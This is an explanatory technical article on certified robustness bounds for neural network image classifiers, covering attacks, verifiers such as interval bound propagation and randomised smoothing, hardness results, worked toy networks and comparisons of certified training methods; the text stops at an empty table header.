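# How architecture, training and data change a neural network's robustness bounds

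## What a robustness bound says and how it is measured

A robustness bound for a neural network is a distance within which changes to an input provably do not change the network's answer. Researchers have developed most of the theory and made nearly all of the measurements on image classifiers.

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale picture and three per pixel for a colour one. The numbers pass through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function, the ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The last layer yields a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. The architecture is the layout of layers, widths and activation functions, and training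 sets the weights. A trained network consists of an architecture, a particular set of weights and any preprocessing of the picture.

A tiny, deliberately chosen change to an input can make a trained classifier change its answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces this discovery to two groups working independently, one of them from computer security. The altered input, called an adversarial example, looks just like the original to a person, but the network puts it in another class. Such changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, so testing with random noise reveals little about the worst case.

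### How large a change

Researchers usually limit the change by choosing a norm, which is a rule for measuring its size, and a perturbation radius ε. All inputs within ε of the original picture form the perturbation ball. The two most common norms are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the list, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the straight-line distance, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

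Pixel values normally run from 0 to 255, and researchers divide them by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 therefore lets every colour value move up or down by as much as eight steps, about 3% of the full range. A mid-grey of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136, and all the pixels can change at once. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and moving every one by eight steps gives an ℓ2 distance of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. But an ℓ2 ball of that radius also contains the picture in which only one pixel has changed, from black to white (distance √3, about 1.73), so a radius can be interpreted only when the norm is known.

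Three datasets supply most of the test pictures:

- MNIST: greyscale handwritten digits, 784 numbers per picture, ten classes; the usual ℓ∞ radii are 0.1 and 0.3.
- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships and cats; the usual radii are 2/255 and 8/255.
- Tiny ImageNet: colour photographs of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes; the usual radius is 1/255.

### Three distances for one picture

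For a given image and trained network, there is a nearest input at which the network's answer changes. *CNN-Cert* (2018) calls the distance from the image to that input the minimum distortion. This distance usually can't be computed exactly, but upper and lower bounds on it can be.

The number above comes from an attack, a program that searches for adversarial examples. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the network's error, and moves the result back into the ball if it has left. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.05, the true distance to the nearest one is at most 0.05. An attack that finds none doesn't show that none exist, because, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, attacks are heuristics and can miss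 adversarial examples.

The lower bound comes from a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in the ball changes the network's answer. Such a proof is called a certificate. If the verifier succeeds at radius 0.02, the true distance is greater than 0.02.

On very small networks, an exact verifier can show how close an attack comes to the smallest change that fools the network. Carlini, Katz and colleagues tested this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. For each of ten pictures, they looked for the smallest ℓ∞ change that would make the network classify it as each of the nine other digits. They started from the distance found by a strong attack and narrowed it by binary search with the exact verifier Reluplex (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases, in which the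 attack's average distance was 0.042 and the true average was 0.038. After adversarial training, which is training on perturbed pictures produced by an attack, it finished 81 cases, and the averages were 0.211 and 0.193. The attack's distances were close to the true ones on average, but in many cases the true distance was 30% or 40% shorter.

Lower bounds tend to be further from the exact distance than attack estimates are. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared their fast bounds with exact distances from Reluplex on small networks. The bounds were two to three times smaller than the exact distances, but took less than a ten-thousandth of the time to compute. For larger networks the exact distance is unknown, so only the gap between the lower bound and the attack estimate can be measured. On ten MNIST images, *A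 Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports proved bounds 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the PGD estimate for networks with normal or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times smaller for networks trained using a verifier's bounds. If attacks do as well on these networks as on the tiny one, most of the gap exists because the proved bounds are too small, but nobody has shown that attacks do as well.

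### From one picture to a test set

A single picture says little about a classifier, so researchers fix ε and count over a whole test set. Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed pictures that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the attacks that someone has tried. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness at ε. The true robust accuracy lies between the last two:

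certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy ≤ natural accuracy

Requiring a correct answer matters because a certificate alone shows only that the answer is stable. Brau and colleagues stress that a network can be confidently wrong throughout a ball.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, measured all three accuracies for many training methods on one architecture, a seven-layer convolutional network called CNN7. Two of their results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 show how much these accuracies can vary. One network was trained adversarially with PGD. The other had certified training, which includes a verifier's bounds in the loss. Its method, MTL-IBP, combines those bounds with the error under attack.

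| Training | Natural accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | ≈ 0% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |

The MTL-IBP network's true robust accuracy is known to within about three percentage points, while the PGD network's could be almost anything up to 72.41%. The "≈ 0" means that the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten pictures, with 1,000 seconds for each. The PGD network may well be the more robust of the two, but it is no use to someone who needs a proof.

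Certified accuracy has risen slowly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists CNN7 networks with certified accuracy of 66.04% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and 35.49% at 8/255. A wider version reaches 28.35% on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255.

### Three ways to a certificate

Bound propagation works on the whole ball at once. The verifier computes the range of values that each neuron can take, layer by layer, until it has limits on the final scores. If the correct class stays ahead of every other class across those limits, no input in the ball can change the answer. The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), keeps one lower and one upper limit per neuron. It is fast, but its limits are loose. When the limits are too loose to decide, the verifier can add branch-and-bound.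 It picks a ReLU whose sum might be positive or negative, treats the two possibilities as separate problems with tighter limits, and keeps splitting until it has proved every part or found an adversarial example. α,β-CROWN, the program that won the 2026 competition, combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound. The method suits the ℓ∞ norm, whose ball is itself a box of lower and upper limits, but it suits ℓ2 badly. Mao and colleagues point out that a box around an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 contains every possible picture.

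A Lipschitz bound gives a certified radius without a search. The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest factor by which it can amplify a change in its input. Given that constant, one can run the network once and compute the radius by dividing the margin, which is the predicted class's score minus the runner-up's, by the constant and a small factor that depends on the norm. However, the constant of an ordinary network is unknown, and computing it is NP-hard even for two layers, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025). Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a safe upper bound, but usually one so large that the radius shrinks to almost nothing. The survey *SoK* (2020) describes the results on general networks as usually trivial. People who want Lipschitz certificates therefore build networks from layers that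 cannot amplify a change in their input and train them to produce large margins.

Randomised smoothing, for which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) is the standard reference, adds random noise to the input many times, lets the network classify each noisy copy and returns the majority answer. The more one-sided the vote, the larger the radius within which the answer cannot change. The method works with any network as a black box, and *SoK* credits it as the only approach of its time to give useful certificates on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. An earlier noise-based method, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018), guaranteed at least 51% accuracy on MNIST under any attack with an ℓ2 size below 1.4. Smoothing needs many runs of the network per answer, and its guarantee holds only with a stated probability and applies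 to the majority vote, not to the network itself. It also performs worse for ℓ∞, where the smoothing results that Mao and colleagues compared with their own reached at most 14.57% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against 35.41% for MTL-IBP.

### Why exact answers are expensive

A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case with either a proof or an adversarial example. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete. When its limits are too wide, the result is "unknown", even though the network may be robust. Adding branch-and-bound makes it complete. One entrant in the 2026 competition, SobolBox, instead samples the network's outputs and reports that a property holds if the sampled range contains no violation. Its developer describes these reports as high-confidence but unsound, because a violation may lie between the samples.

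Complete verification takes a lot of computation because of the ReLUs. Each ReLU is either active and passes its sum on, or inactive and gives zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, and solving a linear program, which computers do quickly, shows whether any input in the ball with those states changes the answer. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex have 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Reluplex still proved several properties of these networks because it could leave many of the ReLUs out of the search.

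Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is NP-complete, which makes a method that is fast on every network very unlikely. Their proof had gaps, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired it. One half of the argument is the observation above: anyone who guesses the right combination of states can confirm the violating input with one linear program, and quick confirmation is what defines the class NP. The other half shows that the problem is as hard as anything in that class. It turns 3SAT, the question whether some choice of true and false satisfies a logical formula, into a question about a network. Inputs stand for the variables and small groups of neurons for "or", "not" and "and", so that a violating input exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Since inputs can be any real number, the network also needs a part that admits only 0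 and 1. The original version of this part let every value in between through. Sälzer and Lange used

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and nowhere else. They went on to show that a single hidden layer is enough to make the problem hard.

Searching for a violating input is NP-complete. Proving that none exists, as a complete verifier does when it certifies, is coNP-complete, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes. Approximating the distance to the nearest violating input is also hard, at least for the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to the input. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true distance for a network of n neurons.

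These results describe the worst case, and a particular network can be far easier to verify. A ReLU that stays active, or stays inactive, for every input in the ball does not need to be split into cases. Only the other ReLUs multiply the number of cases, and how many there are depends on the picture, ε and the weights. The same verifier can therefore finish in seconds on one network and fail to finish on another with the same architecture.

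### What exactly the verifier proves

Brau and colleagues define a verifier as a program that takes a triple (f, x, ε): a trained network, an input and a radius. When it succeeds, it has proved

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x

The architecture affects this statement only through f, which includes every weight. Carlini and colleagues' two MNIST networks had the same layers and widths, but one was trained normally and the other adversarially. On the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both, the average distance to the nearest adversarial example was 0.039 for the first network and 0.165 for the second. For the same picture, a certificate at radius 0.1 could therefore hold for the second network but not the first. Retraining changes f, so the verifier has to start again.

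## Computing bounds for networks that share an architecture

Training can change both how robust a network is and how much of that robustness a verifier can prove. A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to show both effects by hand.

### Three networks, one architecture

Call the inputs x₁ and x₂. Each hidden neuron multiplies them by its own two weights, adds 1 and applies a ReLU. The output is the sum of the two hidden neurons minus 2, and a positive output means the correct class. That is the architecture. Suppose that three training runs produce three different sets of hidden weights:

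- Network A: (1, 1) for one neuron and (1, −1) for the other
- Network B: (1, 0) for both neurons
- Network C: (1, 2) for both neurons

The input to certify is x = (0.5, 0), with a perturbation radius of 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm, so x₁ can lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 and x₂ from −0.3 to 0.3. At x, every hidden neuron has the value 1.5 and all three networks output 1, so testing them on the unperturbed input shows no difference.

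No hidden sum drops below zero anywhere in this ball, so the ReLUs change nothing and each network's output is linear. The output of A is (x₁ + x₂ + 1) + (x₁ − x₂ + 1) − 2 = 2x₁. The output of B is also 2x₁, so A and B are the same function within the ball. Their output ranges from 0.4 to 1.6, so both are robust. The output of C is 2x₁ + 4x₂, which falls to −0.8 at the point (0.2, −0.3), so C is not robust.

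Interval bound propagation (IBP) cannot prove this for network A, where each hidden neuron ranges from 0.9 to 2.1. IBP adds the two lower limits and the two upper limits, then subtracts 2, which gives an output range of −0.2 to 2.2. That range includes negative numbers, so there is no certificate. But the output can never be −0.2, because one neuron reaches 0.9 only when x₂ is −0.3 and the other only when x₂ is +0.3. IBP uses the limits of each neuron but does not account for their shared input. In network B both neurons are lowest at the same point, so the same procedure gives exactly 0.4 to 1.6 and a certificate.

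Repeating the calculation for other values of ε gives the distance at which each network's answer really changes and the distance up to which IBP can prove that it doesn't:

| Network | True output range at ε = 0.3 | IBP range at ε = 0.3 | Answer really changes at | IBP proves every radius below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 to 1.6 | −0.2 to 2.2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
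| C | −0.8 to 2.8 | −0.8 to 2.8 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Ranking the networks by IBP radius would misrepresent their true robustness at x. B's IBP radius is twice A's, although the two networks are equally robust there. A's IBP radius is only slightly larger than C's, although their true distances differ by a factor of three.

A more precise verifier closes the gap for A by carrying a formula in x₁ and x₂ through the network instead of a lower and an upper limit. The x₂ terms then cancel, and the verifier computes the true range. In larger networks, some ReLUs switch between active and inactive within the ball. A single linear formula can't describe those ReLUs exactly, so part of the gap usually remains.

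A and B agree only near x, but *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives two ReLU networks that compute the same function for every input. The function is 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. For inputs between 0 and 1, IBP gives the correct output range of 0 to 1 for one network and a range of 0 to 1.5 for the other. A network's IBP bound therefore depends on how its weights compute the function, as well as on the function itself.

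### The IBP rule and its tightness

The calculation for A follows a general rule. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places IBP at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods and gives the rule in terms of a box with centre c and radius r, where r has one entry per neuron. A layer with weight matrix W and constants b turns this box into a new one:

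new centre = W·c + b

new radius = |W|·r

Here |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The signs don't affect the radius because a weight of −1 reverses an interval without changing its width. At a ReLU, IBP applies the function to the lower and upper limits, then moves on to the next layer. In network A, the first layer has centre (1.5, 1.5) and radius (0.6, 0.6), and the output layer has centre 1 and radius 1.2, which again gives the range −0.2 to 2.2. The procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

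With more than two classes, the verifier computes an upper bound on each wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, and it certifies robustness only if all these bounds are negative.

How much IBP loses is easiest to see without any ReLUs. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, studied deep linear networks, which are stacks of layers W₁ to W_L with no activation functions in between. They compared the IBP box with the best possible one, meaning the smallest box that contains every output the network can really produce:

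radius of the best box = |W_L ⋯ W₂ W₁|·ε

radius of the IBP box = |W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁|·ε

The formula for the best box multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative terms can cancel. IBP takes absolute values at each layer, so nothing can cancel when the matrices are multiplied. The three small networks behave as deep linear networks inside the ball, because all their ReLUs are active there. For A, the product of the two layers is (2, 0), which gives a best radius of 0.6. Taking absolute values at each layer changes the product to (2, 2), which gives IBP a radius of 1.2.

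Propagation tightness, written τ, is the width of the best box divided by the width of the IBP box. It is 0.5 for A and 1 for B. It is also 1 for C, the network that isn't robust, so a high tightness shows only that the IBP range is accurate. Mao, Müller and colleagues proved that the best box around the score differences is enough to determine whether a network is robust. If that box extends to zero or above, some input in the ball prevents the correct class from winning outright. When IBP fails, a better verifier is therefore unlikely to help if the tightness is near 1, but may well succeed if it is low.

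A tightness of 1 places strict constraints on the weights. In network A, x₂ reaches the output along two paths, one through each hidden neuron, and the products of the weights along these paths are +1 and −1. These contributions cancel in the true output but add up to 2 in the IBP radius. For two linear layers, IBP is exact on every box if and only if no input reaches any output along paths of opposite sign. Weights that are all positive satisfy this condition, but such networks perform poorly. Other weights also satisfy it, but their signs are tightly constrained. A network with ten inputs and ten outputs has 100 signs, one for the effect of each input on each output. If none of the weights or overall effects is zero, exact IBP bounds allow only 19 of these signs to be chosen freely. Mao, Müller and colleagues see this restriction as an explanation for why networks lose accuracy when they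 are trained with IBP. Tightness can vary widely with the training method. On one four-layer architecture, it was 0.001 after one method and 0.977 after another.

In a ReLU network, tightness also varies from image to image because different neurons are active. Finding the best box takes too much computation for networks of practical size, so the paper uses a local version, which assumes the ball is so small that no ReLU switches. On a small three-layer MNIST network, where the exact value could be computed, the estimate's average error was at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05, the radius used in training, and 2.2% at 0.1.

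### What the architecture fixes

For an ordinary ReLU architecture, no positive radius holds for all weights. In the small example, if both hidden neurons have the weights (1, t), with t ≥ 0, the output at x is still 1, but the answer changes at a distance of 1/(2 + 2t). This distance is 0.5 for t = 0 (network B), 0.17 for t = 2 (network C) and 0.005 for t = 100, and it approaches zero as t grows. A guarantee that covers every network with a given architecture therefore requires restricting the weights or changing how the network produces its answer.

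Lipschitz-bounded networks restrict the weights. Brau and colleagues describe layers that are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that their Lipschitz constant is at most 1, for every setting of their trainable numbers. A network built from such layers is 1-Lipschitz as a whole, before training, during training and after it. The certified radius in the ℓ2 norm is then

radius = margin / √2

The √2 appears because a change to the input can lower the winning score and raise the runner-up's at the same time. If the vector of scores moves by a Euclidean distance d, the gap between two of them can shrink by as much as √2·d. In the ℓ∞ norm the factor is 2, because both scores can move by the full d in opposite directions.

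The formula for the certified radius is the same for every set of weights, but the margin depends on the weights. To certify a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, a 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of about 0.20 on the picture. If its margin after training is only 0.05, the certified radius is 0.035. Brau and colleagues call a network trained without regard to its margins "certifiable but useless", because its certificates are correct but the certified radii are close to zero.

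A large margin is also weak evidence of robustness when the Lipschitz constant is unknown. Brau and colleagues compared two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of 0.34. The ResNet-56's margin was thirty times larger, but its answer changed at less than a third of the radius certified for the 1-Lipschitz network.

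Randomised smoothing leaves the weights alone and takes the majority vote over noisy copies as the answer. The theorem in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* holds for any network that casts the votes, which is called the base classifier. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class receives a share p of the votes, with p above one half, the majority answer cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

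radius = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, with a fraction p of the area under the curve to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1.28 for p = 0.90 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99.

The formula comes from a worst case. Moving the picture moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The winning class loses votes fastest if the region where the base classifier picks it ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. At the start, a share p of the cloud lies on the winning side, so the boundary is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre. Once the picture has moved that far, the winning class has only half the votes. No larger radius can be proved from σ and the vote shares alone, because for every longer move there is a base classifier with the same shares for which another class wins.

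Here too, training affects the bound, this time by changing the share of votes that the right class gets. With σ = 0.5, a network that gives the right class 90% of the votes has a certified radius of 0.64. Another network with the same architecture and noise, but with 99% of the votes for the right class, has a radius of 1.16. At 50%, the radius is zero. Noisy pictures look so unlike clean ones that a network trained only on clean pictures may never have learned to classify them, so the authors added noise to their training pictures.

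In practice p is estimated from a finite number of votes, which limits the radius even when the votes are unanimous. Certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes around 100,000 noisy copies, all of which must fall in the same class. So two people who certify the same network with different numbers of copies can report different radii.

Brau and colleagues show that the smoothing radius is itself a Lipschitz bound. Converting the vote shares with Φ⁻¹ gives scores that change at a rate of at most 1/σ as the image changes, whatever the base classifier. In both methods, the designer sets the maximum rate at which the scores can change, and training determines how far apart the scores are.

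| Method | Settled before training | Measured on the trained network | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Lipschitz layers | constant of 1 | margin on each picture | margin / √2 |
| Randomised smoothing | noise level σ | vote share p on each picture | σ·Φ⁻¹(p) |

A developer can truthfully claim that an architecture is "certifiable for all weights" even if their network's radii are all close to zero, because the claim only describes the formula for computing the radii. Assessing the network's certified robustness requires its margins or vote shares on a test set, which depend on its weights.

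### Certifiable networks exist for every continuous function

Although IBP is crude in the small example, Baader and colleagues proved that it can, in principle, give tight bounds for accurate networks. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP range on every box of inputs matches the function's true range on that box to within δ. A single point is also a box, so the network's output is within δ of the function's value at every point.

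Their proof constructs the network by cutting the function into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and approximating each slice with a sum of many small bumps on a fine grid. A bump is 1 on its own block of the grid and falls to 0 before the next grid point. The network then clips each sum so that no slice can contribute more than its own height, however much IBP overestimates the bumps. On any box, slices well below the function's true range are fully on and slices well above it are fully off, and IBP computes both exactly. Errors can arise only in the few slices near the top and bottom of the range, and their combined height is small enough to keep the error within δ.

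Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues extended the result from ReLUs to most other common activation functions in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020). A comparable theorem exists for Lipschitz-bounded networks. According to Brau and colleagues, 1-Lipschitz networks of a suitable design can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, but it is not known whether this holds for functions with several outputs, which a classifier with many classes needs.

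Baader and colleagues conclude that every trained network has a counterpart that is just as accurate and that IBP can certify as well as a complete verifier can certify the original. The counterpart exists because the original network is a continuous function. If training does not produce such a network, either the architecture was too small or the optimiser failed. Even the PGD-trained CNN7 network, with its certified accuracy of about 0%, must have such a counterpart.

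One obstacle to using that theorem in practice is that the counterpart may have a different architecture. In the proof, the number of neurons depends on the function and the tolerance, and it grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, a grid with only two values per pixel already has 2⁷⁸⁴ points, or about 10²³⁶. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that any setting of the weights of CNN7, or of any other fixed architecture, will work.

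Wang and colleagues showed that no efficient construction can avoid this. If a fast program could turn any network into a counterpart with nearly exact IBP bounds, running IBP on the counterpart would give the approximate range of the original network's outputs. But they also proved that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, approximating this range is harder than any NP-complete problem. The outputs in their proof lie between 0 and 1, and the result holds for any tolerance below ½. With a tolerance of ½, an answer of ½ would always be close enough. Starting from a robust network does not make the conversion easy. Like the hardness results for verification, this result concerns the worst case, so training may still find certifiable networks for the functions that matter in practice.

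IBP also has limits that hold for every ReLU network. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, considered three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with the middle one in a different class from the other two. The halfway points are −1 and 1, so the best possible classifier is robust at every radius below 1. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can achieve this, but IBP cannot prove it at all those radii for any ReLU network, of any size or shape. A network that is robust at all those radii must output exactly 0 at both −1 and 1, where the classes meet. Mirman and colleagues proved that whenever two inputs share an output, there is a smaller interval strictly between them for which IBP's range includes that output. So there is an interval inside (−1, 1) on which the network is robust but IBP fails to prove it.

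This does not contradict the theorem of Baader and colleagues. For any single radius below 1, such as 0.99, there is a network that IBP can certify on all three points, but no single network works for every radius below 1.

Networks with a single hidden layer face a stricter limit. Mirman and colleagues considered points spaced 2 apart on a line, with alternating classes. They showed that IBP cannot certify all of nine such points at a radius of 0.5, half the largest possible radius, on any network with one hidden layer, whatever its width or weights. The architecture alone therefore rules out certifying all these points with IBP, although robust networks with one hidden layer exist for any number of points.

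The existence theorem also preserves a function's robustness but does not add to it. For a given function, it guarantees a network whose IBP ranges are close to the true ones. If the function changes its answer near a picture, as network C does near x, a close approximation will do the same, and IBP will correctly fail to certify it. The theorem does not provide a function that is both accurate and robust on photographs of ships and cats.

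Baader and colleagues point out that their theorem also doesn't provide a training method. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce a loss on a finite set of pictures, and these steps may not lead to the good set of weights that the theorem shows to exist. When the theorem appeared, the best certified accuracy they could cite for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 was 32.04%, only about three and a half percentage points below that of the CNN7 network in the 2026 competition.

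## Choosing the training algorithm

Training lowers a loss, a measure of how badly the network does on its training pictures. With the architecture fixed as CNN7, changing the loss can raise certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from about zero to more than 60%. It also changes natural accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

### What each loss computes

The usual starting point is the cross-entropy loss. If y_t is the score of the correct class and yᵢ is the score of a wrong class, the loss on one picture is

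loss = ln(1 + sum of exp(yᵢ − y_t) over all wrong classes i)

The loss is close to zero when the correct class is far ahead and grows as a wrong class catches up. Standard training computes it on the unperturbed image. Robust training tries to lower the worst-case loss, which is the highest value the loss takes anywhere in the perturbation ball. Computing this value exactly is as hard as complete verification, so every robust training method uses an estimate.

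PGD training estimates the worst-case loss in the ball around each picture, and never overestimates it. It runs the attack and takes the loss at the point where the attack stops, but other points in the ball may have a higher loss. With a weak attack, the estimate can be far too low. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, describe a failure called catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against a one-step attack still resists that attack, but its accuracy under PGD drops to about 0%.

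IBP training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed by putting IBP's upper bounds on each wrong class's lead over the correct class into the cross-entropy formula. CROWN-IBP does the same with tighter bounds. It uses IBP for the hidden layers, but for the output it carries linear bounds back to the input, so that opposing terms can cancel.

Three newer methods combine an attack with IBP:

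- SABR, from *Certified Training* (2022), runs an attack, draws a small box of radius λε around the point it finds, and applies IBP to that box only. The small box always stays inside the ball. With λ = 1 the method is IBP training, and with λ = 0 it is PGD training.
- TAPS splits the network in two. IBP computes a box for the values that leave the first part, and an attack searches that box for the values that do most harm in the second part. IBP overestimates the loss and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box.
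- MTL-IBP computes both losses in full and adds them with weights: (1 − α) × PGD loss + α × IBP loss.

These combined losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust, even on the training images. A verifier has to prove robustness after training.

The three small networks A, B and C from the hand calculation show what affects each loss. Each network outputs the correct class's score minus the other class's score, so the loss is ln(1 + exp(−output)). At ε = 0.3, A and B are equally robust, but IBP can certify only B. C is not robust.

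| Loss | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| PGD | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.17 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.17 |
| SABR, λ = 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 1.17 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 1.17 |
| IBP | 0.80 | 0.51 | 1.17 |

The standard loss is the same for all three networks. The PGD loss is the same for A and B but higher for C, so lowering it makes a network more robust. The SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP losses are also higher for A than for B. A and B differ only in their hidden neurons' weights on x₂, which are 1 and −1 in A and 0 in B. As A's two weights on x₂ shrink to zero, the PGD loss stays at 0.51, while the IBP loss falls steadily from 0.80 to 0.51. Training with IBP therefore removes opposing weights even where they don't harm robustness.

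### Results on CNN7

Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 with each method and tuned the settings systematically, so older methods were not at a disadvantage. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent. EDAC is a stronger form of adversarial training. Standard training reached a natural accuracy of 91.27%.

| Training | Natural, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Adversarial, 2/255 | Natural, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Adversarial, 8/255 |
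|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67 | ≈ 0 | 72.41 | 78.71 | ≈ 0 | 35.93 |
| EDAC | 89.18 | ≈ 0 | 72.42 | 78.95 | ≈ 0 | 42.48 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 | 48.51 | 35.28 | 35.48 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 57.28 | 48.25 | 32.59 | 32.77 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 65.56 | 52.71 | 35.34 | 36.11 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 61.27 | 62.62 | 49.96 | 35.25 | 35.69 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 64.21 | 66.09 | 51.49 | 35.11 | 35.54 |
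| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 67.69 | 54.28 | 35.41 | 36.02 |

As before, "≈ 0" means only that the verifier proved none of the first ten pictures robust within 1,000 seconds each, not that the networks are fragile. Ten pictures is also a small sample. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, tested another set of PGD-trained CNN7 networks on the first 500 test pictures, giving the verifier up to 600 seconds for each. It certified 1.2% of the pictures for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and none at 8/255, which supports the entries in the table. But on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255 it certified 17.4%, where Mao and colleagues again had "≈ 0". The two networks were trained separately, so their true figures may differ. Even so, a verifier that can certify 17.4% of pictures would certify none of ten randomly chosen ones about 15% of the time.

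The choice of certified training method matters a lot at 2/255, where MTL-IBP is 11 percentage points above IBP in natural accuracy and 8 points above it in certified accuracy. At 8/255, MTL-IBP is almost 6 points ahead in natural accuracy but only 0.13 points ahead in certified accuracy. All the certified training methods except CROWN-IBP have certified accuracies between 35.11% and 35.41% at this radius. These differences are too small to rank the methods, since De Palma's 95% confidence interval for MTL-IBP at 8/255 was 35.06% ± 0.47 over four runs. Kaulen and colleagues also found that IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP each provided some of the best combinations of natural and certified accuracy at 8/255.

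SABR's lead over PGD under attack at 8/255 in the table, 36.11% to 35.93%, probably reflects a weak PGD run. De Palma's PGD-trained CNN7 reached 41.62% at the same radius under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and EDAC reached 42.48%. De Palma, Durand and colleagues did find that pure IBP training beat ten-step PGD training under attack at large radii on CIFAR-10, but on shallower networks and with longer training.

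The certified training methods largely fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six of them on the 10,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.3. All six networks could be certified as robust on 9,180 images, and none could on 452. If the failures were independent, these numbers would be about 6,816 and practically zero. Switching between these methods is therefore unlikely to help with the hardest images.

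### Tightness and unstable neurons

Networks trained with these methods differ in propagation tightness, which is 1 when IBP's box is the best possible. Mao, Müller and colleagues proved that in deep linear networks whose weights meet certain conditions, a small training step that lowers the part of the IBP loss due to the perturbation does not lower tightness. They then measured tightness in a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They included two older methods: COLT, which runs attacks inside approximations of the hidden layers and uses no IBP, and IBP-R, which adds a weak IBP term to adversarial training. These two methods' accuracies come from earlier publications, so small differences between rows mean little.

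| Training | Tightness, 2/255 | Natural, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Natural, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
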